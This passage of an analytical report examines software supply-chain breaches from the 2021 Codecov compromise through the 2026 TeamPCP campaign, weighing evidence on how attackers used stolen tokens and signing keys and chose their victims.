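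"Networks" is also vague. The victims that later gave details mostly described someone copying code from their GitHub accounts, which is serious but much less than controlling a company's internal network. If investigators counted each of those accounts as a network, "hundreds" would be easy to believe.

Codecov's customers should be counted in the same four ways as the users of tj-actions, but the public figures are even poorer. Codecov had claimed more than 29,000 customers on a web page that it deleted after the breach, according to SecurityWeek's *Twilio, HashiCorp Among Codecov Supply Chain Hack Victims*. Nobody has published how many of them ran the malicious script or leaked a secret. Confluent, a data software company and one of the victims, wrote that the attacks had affected more than 1,000 customers, but it didn't give a source or define "affected". The only total for secrets that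 somebody used is the "hundreds" from Reuters' sources.

### What the victims found

At least seven organisations have publicly described follow-on access, in which a thief uses a stolen secret to enter a system beyond the one where they found it. Besides Confluent, they include Rapid7 (2021), the communications company Twilio, the Japanese marketplace Mercari (2021), the insurer Coalition (*Incident report in response to the recent Codecov breach*) and the hosting company Aptible (*Codecov Bash Uploader Compromise*, 2021). The seventh, the project-management software company monday.com, disclosed the intrusion in a filing with the US securities regulator. Tech Newsday's *Codecov Hackers Accessed Monday.com Source Code* (2021) summarises the filing.

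| Organisation | What the intruders reached | What the organisation ruled out or found no sign of |
|---|---|---|
| Twilio | A set of repositories, one with a few customers' email addresses | Changes to its code; access to other customer data |
| Confluent | Private repositories, including source code and references to some customers | Attempted attacks on its products; access to customer data in them |
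| Rapid7 | A few repositories for internal tools, with credentials and some customers' security alerts | Changes to those repositories; access to other company systems or production |
| Aptible | Several repositories and possibly a list of client companies | Use of its deployment and registry passwords; access to customer-owned data |
| Coalition | A set of repositories | Exposure of personal information; changes to its code |
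| monday.com (Tech Newsday) | A read-only copy of its source code and a file of links to customers' public forms | Changes to its code; effects on its products |
| Mercari | Source code containing 27,889 records about users, partners and staff | Harm to users; further access to its services |

In several of these cases, the exposure began in a minor system or project. Rapid7 had used the script on one build server for internal tools, but not on any server that built its products. Aptible had used it for two projects, both web interfaces. The damage depended more on what else the leaked token gave access to than on the importance of the project being tested. Mercari prohibited storing personal information on GitHub, yet the copied code included 17,085 records of payments to users from 2013 and 2014, with bank account numbers.

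Repositories can also contain further secrets. Rapid7 and Mercari both found credentials in the code the intruders had reached, and replaced them. A thief could have used those credentials to break into more systems, much as the tj-actions attacker moved from one project's token to the next. Neither company found that this had happened.

None of the seven found altered code, either, which is reassuring but is limited evidence of what the intruders intended. The tokens that Aptible and Coalition described could only read repositories, and Confluent also described its intruders' access as read-only, so the intruders could not have used that access to plant anything.

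Other companies leaked secrets but found no later intrusion. HashiCorp's private key for signing downloads was exposed, but the company saw no evidence that anyone had used it, according to SecurityWeek. WSO2's *Codecov supply chain breach* reports that the software company replaced its credentials on the day of the announcement and found no evidence of compromise. WSO2 had connected Codecov only to public repositories, so there may have been little worth taking.

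### One token used and two passwords left alone

Aptible's account shows most clearly how the intruders sorted what they had stolen. Aptible's builds exposed three credentials: a GitHub token that could only read code, a password for uploading Docker images to a registry, and a password for deploying applications on Aptible's own platform. Aptible checked the records of all three services and found that the intruders had used the GitHub token to download several repositories but had used neither password.

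In principle, the two passwords were more dangerous than the read-only GitHub token, because someone who can upload images or deploy applications can change what a company runs. The intruders may have wanted source code above all, or they may have planned to read the code before deciding what to do with the passwords. The token may also have been easier to use. GitHub works the same way for every customer, so one program can try thousands of GitHub tokens, while a password for a small hosting platform requires someone to learn how that platform works. Aptible replaced all three credentials on April 15, so the intruders may also have run out of time to use the passwords.

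The wider pattern agrees with Aptible's case, but the public cases probably overstate how much the intruders concentrated on GitHub. GitHub detected suspicious use of its own tokens and warned Twilio, Aptible and Coalition on April 22 and Mercari the next day, while a company whose cloud key had leaked might have had nobody to warn it. Aptible's case is more useful evidence because the company looked for misuse of the other credentials and found none. Still, a company can easily miss this kind of access in its own checks. Twilio checked its exposed credentials "to the best of our ability" and found no abuse before GitHub's warning revealed the cloned repositories.

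### Break-ins after the script was clean

The theft of secrets ended on April 1, but the break-ins continued. The intruders copied Coalition's repositories on April 12. Codecov had known about the breach for 11 days by then, but its customers had not yet heard. The intruders had also copied Twilio's repositories before Codecov notified the company. Mercari found several intrusions into its GitHub account starting on January 31, then a concentrated burst from April 13 to 18. It had begun revoking its exposed credentials on April 16, so the intruders were still getting in two days later.

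The intruders probably realised on April 1 that they had been discovered, because their line disappeared from the script and the stolen data stopped arriving. Rapid7's scans last detected the second collection server on that date. After that, their supply of working secrets could only shrink, and a rush to use the best ones before customers replaced them would explain the activity in mid-April. But this reading relies on precise dates from only two victims, and Mercari's first intrusions don't fit a plan of collecting for two months and then breaking in. Mercari's dates look more like a program testing tokens as they arrived, followed by a second, more thorough visit. That would also fit what Reuters' sources said about automation.

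Coalition had already stopped using Codecov by the time of the announcement, but the token Codecov had held for reading Coalition's GitHub account still worked.

### Did the intruders prefer technology companies?

In mid-May 2021, The Record's *Security firm Rapid7 says Codecov hackers accessed some of its source code* listed only four companies that had admitted being affected: HashiCorp, Confluent, Twilio and Rapid7. All four sell technology to other businesses, which fits the unnamed investigator's account but doesn't necessarily confirm it.

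It would be weak confirmation, partly because the list was incomplete. It left out Aptible, which had posted its account on a status page on April 27, and Coalition, which had updated its own on May 7. Both also sell to businesses, so adding them makes the pattern look stronger, but their absence shows how much the list depended on where a company published and who noticed. Coalition wrote that it had no formal obligation to disclose but did so because it would advise its customers to do the same. A manufacturer that lost some source code but no personal data might well have kept quiet.

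Mercari and monday.com had the most obvious outside pressure to disclose. Mercari had exposed bank details and was reporting to Japan's privacy regulator, and monday.com was preparing to sell shares in the United States. Neither is a security company, and Mercari's main business is helping people sell things to each other, so the two fit the investigator's description less closely than most of the others. We would expect this if voluntary disclosure had skewed the list, but two cases are too few to show that it did, and monday.com does provide a service to many businesses.

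Even intruders choosing at random would have hit many technology companies, because only organisations that write and test software have much use for a code coverage tool. The customer page that Codecov deleted also named Procter & Gamble, the clothing company Lululemon and the Canadian bank RBC, none of which was on The Record's list. But nobody outside the investigation knows whether these companies' builds ran the malicious script, whether they leaked a working token, or whether somebody used that token and the company didn't disclose it.

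A fair test would compare all the customers that leaked a working GitHub token, to see whether the intruders used technology suppliers' tokens more often or returned to them more persistently. GitHub might have been able to run that test from its logs. By April 29 Codecov had also obtained some of the stolen variables and evidence of how the intruders may have used them. Investigators could therefore have had good grounds for what they told Reuters, even though those grounds aren't in the public record.

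The list of named victims is weak evidence that the attackers favoured technology suppliers, because we would expect much the same list if they had tried every GitHub token they had and technology companies had been the most willing to talk. The preference is still plausible, since a thief who wanted access to many more companies would have good reason to start with their suppliers. Mercari's case suggests that even if the attackers did favour technology suppliers, they also went after other companies. There is better evidence that they sorted by type of credential.

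### No named culprit

Codecov said it had been unable to determine conclusively who was responsible, and no government or security company appears to have publicly named anyone since. Early reports often compared the breach to SolarWinds, an attack through network management software that the US government attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The comparison was about the method and possible scale, and is not evidence that the same group carried out both attacks.

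Rapid7 found two Russian web addresses that still pointed to the first collection server after the redirect to Codecov was gone. If Rapid7 was right that the server's owner had discovered the tampering, the addresses probably belonged to that owner, who may have been another victim.

The method doesn't show that a state was responsible either. In July 2020 a hacker stole customers' GitHub and GitLab tokens from Waydev, a company that analyses programmers' work, and used them to enter those customers' systems. The Record's *Codecov discloses 2.5-month-long supply chain attack* cites that case as a precedent and names the digital bank Dave as one of the victims.

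The Codecov intruders' motive is unclear. Rapid7, Twilio, Confluent, Mercari, Coalition and Aptible mention no ransom demand in their statements. That is consistent with a spy collecting source code, but also with a criminal who was still reading it when the tokens stopped working.

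## What a stolen signing key allows

HashiCorp makes tools that companies use to run their cloud systems. Its builds exposed secrets to the altered Codecov script, including a signing key, a private key used to sign software so that users can verify who made it. A thief with this key could produce malicious software that looked genuine to HashiCorp's customers, whereas a stolen GitHub token mostly gives access to the code of the company that lost it.

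### Checking a download, before and after a theft

For each release, HashiCorp publishes its programs as compressed archives, along with a list of the archives' hashes and a signature on that list. HashiCorp signs only the list, but this protects every archive on it, because an altered archive would no longer match its hash. HashiCorp makes the signature with GPG, a common program for signing and encrypting files, using a private key that it keeps secret. It publishes the matching public key, which others can use to check signatures but not to make them.

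Suppose a user downloads Terraform, HashiCorp's best-known tool, in early January 2021, before the Codecov breach. Following HashiCorp's instructions, they import the public key and compare its fingerprint with the one on the company's security page. GPG confirms that the signature on the list of hashes is valid, and the user computes the archive's hash and finds it in the list. If somebody had swapped the archive, its hash would not match the one in the list, and if they had also rewritten the list, the signature check would fail.

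Codecov's unsigned checksum was useful only because it was stored apart from the script. HashiCorp can keep its signed list of checksums on the same server as the archives, because someone who takes over the server still can't sign a new list without the signing key.

By March, the thieves may have the private key. With it, they can add malicious code to Terraform, put the new archive's hash in the list and sign the list. A user who repeats every step from January gets the same results.

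HashiCorp revoked the key in April, but how GPG now treats a forged signature depends on what the user has imported. If they have imported the revocation notice, GPG warns them that the key was revoked. If they have only HashiCorp's new public key, GPG can't verify the signature. If they have the old public key without the revocation notice, GPG still reports the signature as good, as it did before the revocation.

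Revoking a stolen key also casts doubt on genuine releases. In *Key Superseded signature type*, a message to a mailing list about the standard GPG follows, Neal explained that old signatures remain valid when a maker merely retires a key, but all become suspect after a compromise. The date on a GPG signature doesn't prove that it was made before the theft, because the signer sets the date and a thief could choose an earlier one. The maker therefore has to check its old releases and sign them again.

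### Getting the forged file to a user

An attacker who steals a signing key still has to get a forged file onto a customer's computer. Kovacs, in *Mozilla Issues New Firefox GPG Key Following Exposure*, gives three examples of how they might do this: a compromised mirror (a copy of a download site), another download path, or social engineering. Social engineering would suit an attacker who has already picked a company, since they could send its engineers a link to an "urgent update" without access to the software maker's servers.

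Attackers do not always need the key. Terraform uses plug-ins called providers to connect to services such as Amazon's cloud. In *Signature verification with provider network mirrors*, a user of HashiCorp's forum complained that Terraform does not verify signatures on providers that come from a mirror. Whoever controls such a mirror could alter the providers without stealing anything from HashiCorp.

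A stolen signing key is most dangerous when the attacker also has the password for publishing releases, and a build job may well hold both. According to Techzine's *Malicious Python package poses new supply chain threat*, attackers in 2026 exploited a flaw in a GitHub workflow of elementary-data, a Python package with over a million downloads a month, to steal signing keys and publish a malicious version.

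HashiCorp may have faced the same risk. In *HCSEC-2021-12* (2021), its bulletin on the Codecov breach, the company acknowledged that its builds had potentially exposed several other secrets along with the key. It didn't name them, so outsiders can't tell whether any gave access to its release site.

### HashiCorp's response, April 15 to 26, 2021

HashiCorp began investigating on April 15, the day Codecov announced the breach, and found that a small subset of its code repositories and build pipelines had used the altered script. In its original bulletin, HashiCorp wrote that the key "was exposed", but in answers added on April 27 it listed the key among secrets that were "potentially exposed". The second wording is probably more accurate, because the script was malicious only some of the time and HashiCorp described checking what its builds had held, which doesn't establish what reached the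 intruders' server.

HashiCorp created a new key pair on April 19. By April 22, when it published the bulletin, it had revoked the old key and re-signed most of its existing releases. If the intruders took the key on the first day of the Codecov breach, they had it for 81 days before the company revoked it.

Re-signing was also risky, because a new signature would have made an altered release look trustworthy again. HashiCorp examined logs, signatures and storage records, and compared its releases with copies it knew to be good. It also reviewed activity in its source code repositories during the exposure. It found no malicious changes.

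The exposed key signed only the hash lists. HashiCorp used other keys, which the breach did not affect, to sign its Mac and Windows programs and its packages for Debian and RPM, the two main Linux packaging systems. A forged Windows program would therefore have lacked HashiCorp's Windows signature, although a user who checked only the hash list wouldn't have noticed. Plain Linux archives had no second signature to check. HashiCorp tells users of Alpine Linux, a small system popular for containers, to install its tools from these archives because it publishes no Alpine packages.

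Nobody has reported any misuse of the key. HashiCorp had found no evidence of unauthorised use by April 22. When it closed its initial investigation on May 4, it had found no altered code or programs and no disclosure of customer data.

HashiCorp's checks are good evidence that nobody replaced a file on its own servers, but they could easily have missed a forged release sent directly to one customer. A thief with a signing key can sign files on their own computer, leaving HashiCorp with no record of it, whereas every use of a stolen GitHub token goes through GitHub, which can notice it.

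### Why Terraform needed new releases

Terraform checks some signatures automatically. When a user sets up a project, Terraform downloads the providers the project needs and verifies them with a public key built into the program. HashiCorp revoked the key on April 22 but couldn't remove it from copies of Terraform that customers had already installed. VentureBeat pointed out at the time that the automatic check was still using the revoked key.

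On April 26, HashiCorp released updates with the new key for five series of Terraform, from 0.11 to 0.15. According to its statement in *HashiCorp is the latest victim of Codecov supply chain attack*, HashiCorp relied until then on TLS, which encrypts web connections and confirms the server's identity. A thief with only the key could not have inserted a forged provider into a download from HashiCorp's real server.

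HashiCorp also had to keep older copies of Terraform working, so it added a second signature, made with the new key, to each existing provider release and left the old signature in place. Those copies continued to trust the exposed key until their owners upgraded. Older versions in the 0.13 to 0.15 series also accepted providers signed with the new key, but labelled them "self-signed". For most of the 0.12 series, HashiCorp's registry held back the newly signed providers and displayed a warning to upgrade.

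In 2021, programs with outdated copies of HashiCorp's key could have accepted a forgery. The replacement key caused the opposite problem in April 2026. It was due to expire on April 18, so HashiCorp extended it to 2030 and told users in *HCSEC-2026-03* (2026) that they should not need to do anything. That weekend, several tools that download Terraform began rejecting genuine releases because they contained older copies of the key with the original expiry date. Fee (2026) notes in *HashiCorp GPG Key Expired* that an announcement can't update a key built into a program. Fee works for Scalr, a competitor, but HashiCorp also acknowledged the errors and had to fix one of its own installers.

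### Signing keys exposed at other companies

HashiCorp is the only Codecov victim known to have had a signing key exposed. Confluent also replaced its signing key, but it called this a precaution and said it had "no indication" that anyone had compromised the key. Rapid7 and Coalition said publicly that they had replaced credentials but did not mention a signing key. The same is true of Twilio in the statement SecurityWeek quoted.

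Some projects had arranged their builds so that Codecov's script could not reach a signing key. Gaynor (2021) reported in *codecov security incident* that a group of Python cryptography projects used Codecov in many test jobs, but none of those jobs held secrets or produced releases.

A breach at CircleCI, which runs builds for its customers, put more signing keys at risk. On January 4, 2023, CircleCI told customers to replace every secret they had stored with it. Datadog (2023), Grafana Labs (2023) and InfluxData (*Linux package signing key rotation*, 2023) identified signing keys among those secrets. HashiCorp also identified signing keys, but *HCSEC-2023-01* (2023) covers those "stored in or connected to" CircleCI.

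| Company | Signing keys at risk through CircleCI | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Datadog | An old key for RPM packages, with its passphrase | Told customers to remove the key from their machines |
| InfluxData | A key for Linux packages | Replaced it on January 26 and scheduled its revocation for April 27 |
| Grafana Labs | Two keys, one for programs and one for Helm charts (installation templates) | Replaced the first and stopped signing Helm charts |
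| HashiCorp | Keys for Linux packages, Windows programs and Apple programs | Revoked the Windows key on January 5 and the others on April 24 |

None of the four reported any misuse or confirmed that a key had been stolen. Datadog had no indication that its key had leaked, so "at risk" describes its case better than "stolen".

Datadog's key had signed only older versions of the Agent, a program that customers install on their servers to monitor them. The key was still a risk because many servers might continue to trust it. Datadog noted that a thief would have to get a forged package into a repository that the customer's servers used. It also gave customers a script that searched their servers for packages that were signed with the old key but not built by Datadog. This search could find a forgery sent to a single customer, whereas HashiCorp's checks in 2021 could not find one because they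 examined only its own files.

The keys that HashiCorp replaced in 2023 belonged to the same systems that the Codecov breach had not affected. HashiCorp replaced the Linux key because it couldn't prove that the key had not leaked, according to a reply in *Hashicorp package repos and cloud-init*. The dates in the table differ because revocation works differently on each system. HashiCorp's Windows signatures carry a secure timestamp, so Windows can identify programs signed before the revocation and keep running them. Apple's computers would not have run any HashiCorp program signed with the revoked certificate, so HashiCorp gave users about three months to download new copies. It planned to revoke the keys sooner if it saw signs of misuse.

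Other key replacements don't belong in this count. OpenNMS, which makes network monitoring software, changed its signing keys after the CircleCI breach, but RangerRick (2023) wrote in *Security update mandatory GPG key rotation for Meridian and Horizon* that OpenNMS had no evidence that any particular credential had leaked. Mozilla replaced a key in 2026 after accidentally adding it to a private code repository. Grafana Labs replaced one in August 2023 after unintentionally sharing it, according to *Grafana security update* (2023).

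More recent attacks have also led companies to replace signing keys without proof that anyone had stolen them. In May 2026, attackers copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories after an employee installed a malicious code editor extension. As a precaution, GitHub replaced the key that signs Enterprise Server, the version of its software that customers run themselves, as it explained in *Investigation update* (2026). The month before, OpenAI had revoked a certificate for its Mac apps after its signing workflow ran a malicious package, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI revokes macOS app certificate* (2026).

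### From a software maker to its customers

A software maker's signing key is useful to a thief because customers already trust it. For scale, *Hashicorp IPO*, a forum post that draws on the company's 2021 share prospectus, reports that about 11,500 organisations had downloaded at least one HashiCorp product, including around 79% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. Users had downloaded the products 100 million times in one financial year, a figure Meritech also reports in *HashiCorp IPO*. Automated builds may download the same program repeatedly, so the number of organisations is a better guide to how many companies a thief could reach.

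The damage an attacker can do with a stolen signing key also depends on what the signed software does. Terraform, for example, usually runs with credentials that let it create and change its users' cloud systems. An attacker who got a forged copy into a bank's builds might gain control of much of the bank's cloud without stealing those credentials separately.

This makes a software maker a likely choice for a second attack. An attacker sorting through thousands of stolen secrets would have more reason to pursue HashiCorp's key than a key from a company that writes software only for itself. That would also explain why, as an investigator told Reuters, the Codecov intruders put extra effort into software makers.

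HashiCorp's case doesn't show that the intruders reasoned this way. They may never have received the key, or may have had it for weeks without finding a way to deliver a forged release.

If the attackers did want to use the key, they had good reason to be selective. Someone would probably have noticed a forged release sent to thousands of customers, and HashiCorp would have revoked the key. Sending the release to one company would have given the attackers a better chance of using the key again.

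## How victims were chosen in later breaches, from 2022 to 2026

Nobody has published the logs that could settle whether the Codecov intruders preferred certain companies. A year after that breach, GitHub described such logs from a similar theft, in which an intruder stole tokens from Heroku and Travis CI, two services that connect to GitHub. The logs showed what the intruder did with the tokens.

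### Heroku and Travis CI: choosing by name

Heroku, which Salesforce owns, hosts customers' applications, and Travis CI builds software for its customers. Both need access to customers' code. When a customer grants this access, GitHub issues an OAuth token, which lets the service act for the customer without knowing their password. Wise reports in *April 2022 Incident Review* that an intruder downloaded customers' tokens from a Heroku database on April 7, 2022. The intruder got in through one of Heroku's automated accounts, using a credential stored in an archived private repository. Heroku believed that another outside service had exposed that repository, but never confirmed which one.

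The intruder began using the tokens the next day. According to GitHub's *Security alert* (2022), the intruder first listed the organisations that most of the affected users belonged to. A GitHub organisation is a shared account, usually named after a company or project, so the lists showed roughly who each user worked for. The intruder then picked targets from these lists, looked up their private repositories and copied some of those repositories. GitHub concluded that the attacks were "highly targeted".

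This is the best public evidence of selection in any of the later breaches, because it rules out the usual alternative explanations for a short list of victims. The tokens must have worked, because the intruder used them to list the users' organisations. The intruder also never looked at the other users' repositories, so could not have known whether they held anything worth taking. The intruder seems to have dismissed many users based only on the names of their organisations.

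GitHub counted dozens of organisations whose private code the intruder had downloaded. It separately notified others whose repositories the intruder had listed but not copied. GitHub did not publish how many organisations were in that second group or how many tokens were stolen, so we can't calculate what share of the exposed organisations the intruder chose.

The intruder also ran out of time. GitHub noticed the activity on April 12, and Heroku revoked its tokens after GitHub's public warning on April 15. Some organisations may have escaped only because the intruder had not reached them yet. But someone who meant to copy everything would have had little reason to sort users by organisation first.

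GitHub could see which organisations the intruder picked but not why. It named one victim, npm, the package registry it owns. Consensys (2022), a blockchain software company, said the campaign had also affected it. Two known victims are too few to show what the intruder was looking for.

The intruder who attacked npm seems to have chosen victims a second time. They copied private npm code containing keys for Amazon's cloud, and used one of those keys to get into npm's own systems. According to GitHub's *npm security update* (2022), they took an old archive of about 100,000 users' login details and a list of every private package on the registry. But they copied the contents of only a small number of private packages, all belonging to two organisations that GitHub did not name. GitHub found no sign that the intruder had altered any package.

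The package list was dated April 10, two days before GitHub detected the intrusion, so the intruder may have planned to take more. Still, a random sample of the registry's private packages would probably come from more than two organisations.

Heroku customers may have lost other secrets too. Heroku discovered only on May 16 that the intruder had downloaded settings from its build service on the day of the token theft. Unlike the GitHub tokens, any keys in those settings could have worked on many different services, so no single company would have seen every use.

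### CircleCI's customers and the limits of a small count

On December 16, 2022, malware on a CircleCI engineer's laptop stole a session cookie, a small file that keeps a user logged in. The attacker could then pose as the engineer without passing the login checks again. On December 22, the attacker copied customers' environment variables, tokens and keys. CircleCI had encrypted this data, but the attacker also took the encryption keys from a running program.

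On December 29, a customer reported suspicious GitHub activity to CircleCI, which learned the next day that someone had compromised the customer's GitHub token. By the time CircleCI published its incident report, "fewer than 5 customers" had reported unauthorised access to other systems.

The only confirmed cases of follow-on access come from those few customers' own reports to CircleCI. The company acknowledged that it could not know whether anyone had used the other secrets. The number may be small because the thief picked out the most useful keys, or because other customers replaced their keys in time, never noticed an intrusion or didn't report it.

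CircleCI advised customers to search their GitHub logs for downloads of whole repositories, which suggests that the thief copied code at least once. The company did not describe the thief sorting the secrets. The thief may have chosen victims by what their secrets gave access to, but the evidence does not establish this.

Many more customers had to assume that their secrets were exposed. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Incident on 2023-01-05* (2023) records that secrets used to run services on its cloud platform were exposed. The ministry took about four weeks to close the incident, so a thief might have had plenty of time to try any keys that it had not yet replaced.

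### A store key worth $8.5 million

Trust Wallet makes software for holding cryptocurrency, including a Chrome extension. In November 2025, a worm (a program that spreads by itself) called Shai-Hulud, also spelled Sha1-Hulud, was moving through npm packages and stealing developers' credentials. Trust Wallet believes the worm exposed its developers' GitHub secrets, which gave an attacker the extension's source code and a key for publishing it in the Chrome Web Store.

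The attacker registered a web address that resembled one of Trust Wallet's and built a version of the extension that sent users' wallet data there. They used the stolen key to upload it, bypassing Trust Wallet's review. The store approved and released it on December 24. Trust Wallet identified 2,520 drained wallet addresses and losses of about $8.5 million.

A thief with HashiCorp's signing key would still have needed a way to deliver a forged file, whereas Trust Wallet's store key provided one, along with direct access to users' money. The store key is a good example of a secret worth pursuing for what it lets an attacker do, and it still worked more than three weeks after it leaked.

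The theft from the wallets is well established, and Trust Wallet described the link to the worm as "likely", with high confidence. The attacker clearly prepared for this one company, but it is harder to say whether they picked it from a large collection of stolen secrets. Trust Wallet found that the attacker's addresses had also received money from wallets unrelated to its product, so the attacker may have been robbing several groups of users at once.

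An attack in October 2026 shows in more detail how thieves check what their stolen secrets give access to. It used LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets programs send requests to many companies' AI models. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that LiteLLM had put in a public repository in May. The company removed the file containing the key but did not revoke the key. An attacker eventually used it to obtain GitHub tokens, and a malicious version of the library came out on October 21.

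The malicious version stayed on PyPI for about two hours. Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models each account could use. Someone with that access could run expensive models at the owner's expense or sell the access.

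The tests are direct evidence that the attacker was sorting secrets by what they gave access to. They don't show which accounts the attacker later exploited, and 49,000 downloads could come from far fewer organisations.

### TeamPCP's route from Trivy to LiteLLM

Another group had reached LiteLLM seven months earlier through Trivy, an Aqua Security tool that scans software for known weaknesses. Companies often run Trivy in their builds. On February 27, 2026, an attacker exploited a Trivy workflow that used the pull_request_target trigger and stole credentials. Aqua began revoking them on March 1 but left at least one working. On March 19, the group called TeamPCP published a malicious version of the scanner and altered the GitHub actions that run it.

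*TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026), by the security company CloudSEK, reports that the malicious code in users' builds searched the runner for secrets, then started the normal scan so the job appeared to work. It searched the memory of running programs on GitHub's hosted runners, but looked more widely on companies' own machines, including for cloud keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

CloudSEK found no proof that TeamPCP had chosen Trivy in advance. An automated account was scanning GitHub for vulnerable projects at about the time of the first theft, so the weakness may have turned up in a general search. The later attacks look more deliberate. According to Sophos' *Vect and TeamPCP partner for ransomware campaigns*, TeamPCP used credentials from the Trivy attack to enter Checkmarx, another security company, on March 23. It then published malicious versions of LiteLLM on March 24 and of a library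 from the communications company Telnyx on March 27.

LiteLLM's build had exposed credentials for publishing to PyPI and two Docker image registries. TeamPCP apparently used the PyPI credential, but misuse of the other two has not been established. Investigators have not published the exact build job or token that connects Trivy to LiteLLM, but LiteLLM and a PyPI security advisory both trace the malicious releases to Trivy, and the timing fits.

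TeamPCP therefore seems to have favoured secrets that let it publish software to still more companies. Reuters' sources attributed the same preference to the Codecov intruders, but the evidence for TeamPCP is better because anyone could examine the malicious releases. Those releases may also exaggerate the preference, because investigators will notice a poisoned package much sooner than a thief quietly reading one company's files.

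The group also returned to victims whose credentials still worked. On May 9 it published a malicious version of another Checkmarx tool and left a message mocking the company for failing to replace its secrets "again". If the message was accurate, the group may have targeted Checkmarx again more for its slow response than for anything special about the company.

### From TeamPCP to Vect and Lapsus$

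Vect, which first appeared on December 31, 2025, supplies ransomware to other criminals, known as affiliates, who carry out the attacks. In spring 2026 it announced a partnership with TeamPCP. Sophos dates the announcement to late March, while Vectra AI's *VECT and TeamPCP* dates a public post on BreachForums, a criminal forum, to April 16. TeamPCP would provide access from stolen credentials, and Vect would provide the ransomware. Vect also offered an affiliate key to each of the forum's more than 300,000 members.

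Vectra AI interprets this as the attackers selecting victims after the theft. In its account, TeamPCP chose popular packages, and Vect then searched the stolen credentials for companies to extort. This division of labour is plausible, but there is little public evidence of how Vect chose its targets. Vect's announcement threatened "all affected companies", which suggests that it did not select among them.

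The results were far smaller than the threat. On its leak site, where it names organisations it says it has robbed, Vect labelled two victims as coming from the Trivy and LiteLLM campaign. Flare's *Supply Chain Ransomware* calls these two confirmed, though a listing alone is only the criminals' claim. Sophos reports at least one verified case in which somebody used credentials from TeamPCP to deploy Vect's ransomware, but doesn't name the victim or explain why the attackers picked it.

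Rankiteo lists Guesty, a property-management software company, among Vect's "confirmed" victims, with 700 gigabytes stolen. Without a statement from the company or an investigator, it is safer to treat this claim as an allegation.

Vect may have attacked few companies because it was selective, or because it failed elsewhere. Many of the keys had probably stopped working by April. Researchers also found that a flaw in Vect's software permanently destroyed any file over 128 kilobytes, so even victims who paid could not recover most of their data. Experienced criminals may have stayed away for that reason.

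TeamPCP later said it had never used Vect's encryption software, only its own, called CipherForce. This doesn't contradict the verified case, since Vect or one of its affiliates could have done the encrypting. CipherForce's leak site had listed six victims in February, before the malicious Trivy release, so they shouldn't be counted among that release's victims.

TeamPCP also worked with Lapsus$, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. Lapsus$ listed Checkmarx on its leak site, and TeamPCP confirmed that they were partners in that attack. Flare describes a transfer of data stolen from GitHub to Lapsus$ for $95,000. In both cases TeamPCP had already broken into the company. Buyers of stolen files can choose whom to extort, but they would need working credentials to choose whom to break into next, and there is much less public evidence of credential sales.

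Attackers altered Checkmarx's software, which confirms an intrusion but doesn't prove that Lapsus$ held what it claimed to have taken from the company. An AI start-up also confirmed in April that the wider campaign had affected it.

TeamPCP could also gain access from other attackers. In May it offered $1,000 in cryptocurrency to whoever carried out the largest attack with the Shai-Hulud worm, whose code had just appeared online. It scored entrants by how often people downloaded the packages they compromised, which rewarded size and left the choice of individual victims for later. According to the security company Dataminr, quoted by Krebs on Security, TeamPCP intended to buy any useful access that entrants obtained.

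These arrangements make it hard to say who selected a victim. An analyst at Google told Krebs on Security that TeamPCP was a community of skilled individuals with no single operator. Its members are also linked to earlier uses of Shai-Hulud, but that link doesn't show they robbed Trust Wallet, which has not named a culprit.

### What 2,500 organisations and 434,000 pipelines measure

In August 2026 CloudSEK connected the campaign to more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 CI/CD pipelines. Both figures describe potential exposure, so they include organisations whose builds may have run malicious code, whether or not anyone stole a secret from them. CloudSEK warned against treating the figures as a count of victims.

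Other reports dropped that distinction. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) makes the stronger claim in its headline, but the article adds that the figures are a reconstruction that needs independent checking. Krebs on Security went further and reported that the attack had harvested secrets from all 2,500. SC Media also named Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business, Samsung and Salesforce as potentially affected, which is not evidence that anyone entered their systems.

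The larger figure probably counts repeated events. NopalCyber (2026) describes the 434,000 as pipeline runs, and Qualysec says one captured file may correspond roughly to one job run. A company that scans its code after every change could therefore appear hundreds of times. A sample of 35 organisations that CloudSEK considered especially reliable contained 16,131 runs, or about 460 per organisation. CloudSEK also recorded 8,844 "secrets" in that sample, but cautioned that they were not all different and had not been confirmed as stolen.

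Sources disagree on how long the malicious LiteLLM versions were available. LiteLLM reported about 40 minutes, but Qualysec cites a PyPI report of 2 hours and 32 minutes between the first upload and the quarantine. An estimate based on the shorter period could miss many builds.

Australian police gave a lower number of organisations at a press conference in August. They estimated that the code had "potentially compromised" more than 1,000 organisations and enabled the theft of over half a million credentials, according to the transcript in ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026). Sophos gives very similar figures, so the two may share a source.

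| Figure | Who gave it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2,500 organisations | CloudSEK | Possible exposure |
| About 434,000 pipelines | CloudSEK | Possible exposure, probably with repeated runs |
| More than 1,000 organisations | Australian police (ramimac.me) | Potential compromise |
| 154 organisations attacked | Vect (Sophos) | A boast about its own attacks, not specific to TeamPCP |
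| Two victims labelled as from the campaign | Vect's leak site (Sophos) | The criminals' claim |
| At least one ransomware deployment | Sophos | Verified use of TeamPCP's stolen credentials by Vect's side |

The last row covers only ransomware, so it leaves out Checkmarx and LiteLLM, where attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious software. The row may also grow, since, according to NopalCyber, the FBI warned in July 2026 that criminals were likely to use the stolen credentials long after the theft.

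### The arrests in Perth

Australian police searched properties in and around Perth on August 26, 2026, and charged two men aged 21 and 23. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that the men face 14 charges between them. An FBI representative called one of them TeamPCP's alleged leader. The Australian authorities allege that both were "principal participants" in the group, but the charges are unproven.

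The police did not name any victims or describe how the group picked them. A police commander said the group could have sold its access to other criminals, stolen data or demanded ransoms, but his remark doesn't confirm a sale to Vect. One of the men is charged with supplying data to commit a computer offence, which might refer to passing on credentials.

Better evidence may come from the devices the police seized. The police took about 100 terabytes of data from one address and expected it to reveal more victims. The data could also contain messages or sales records that show who chose the victims.

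### The workflow campaign of late 2026

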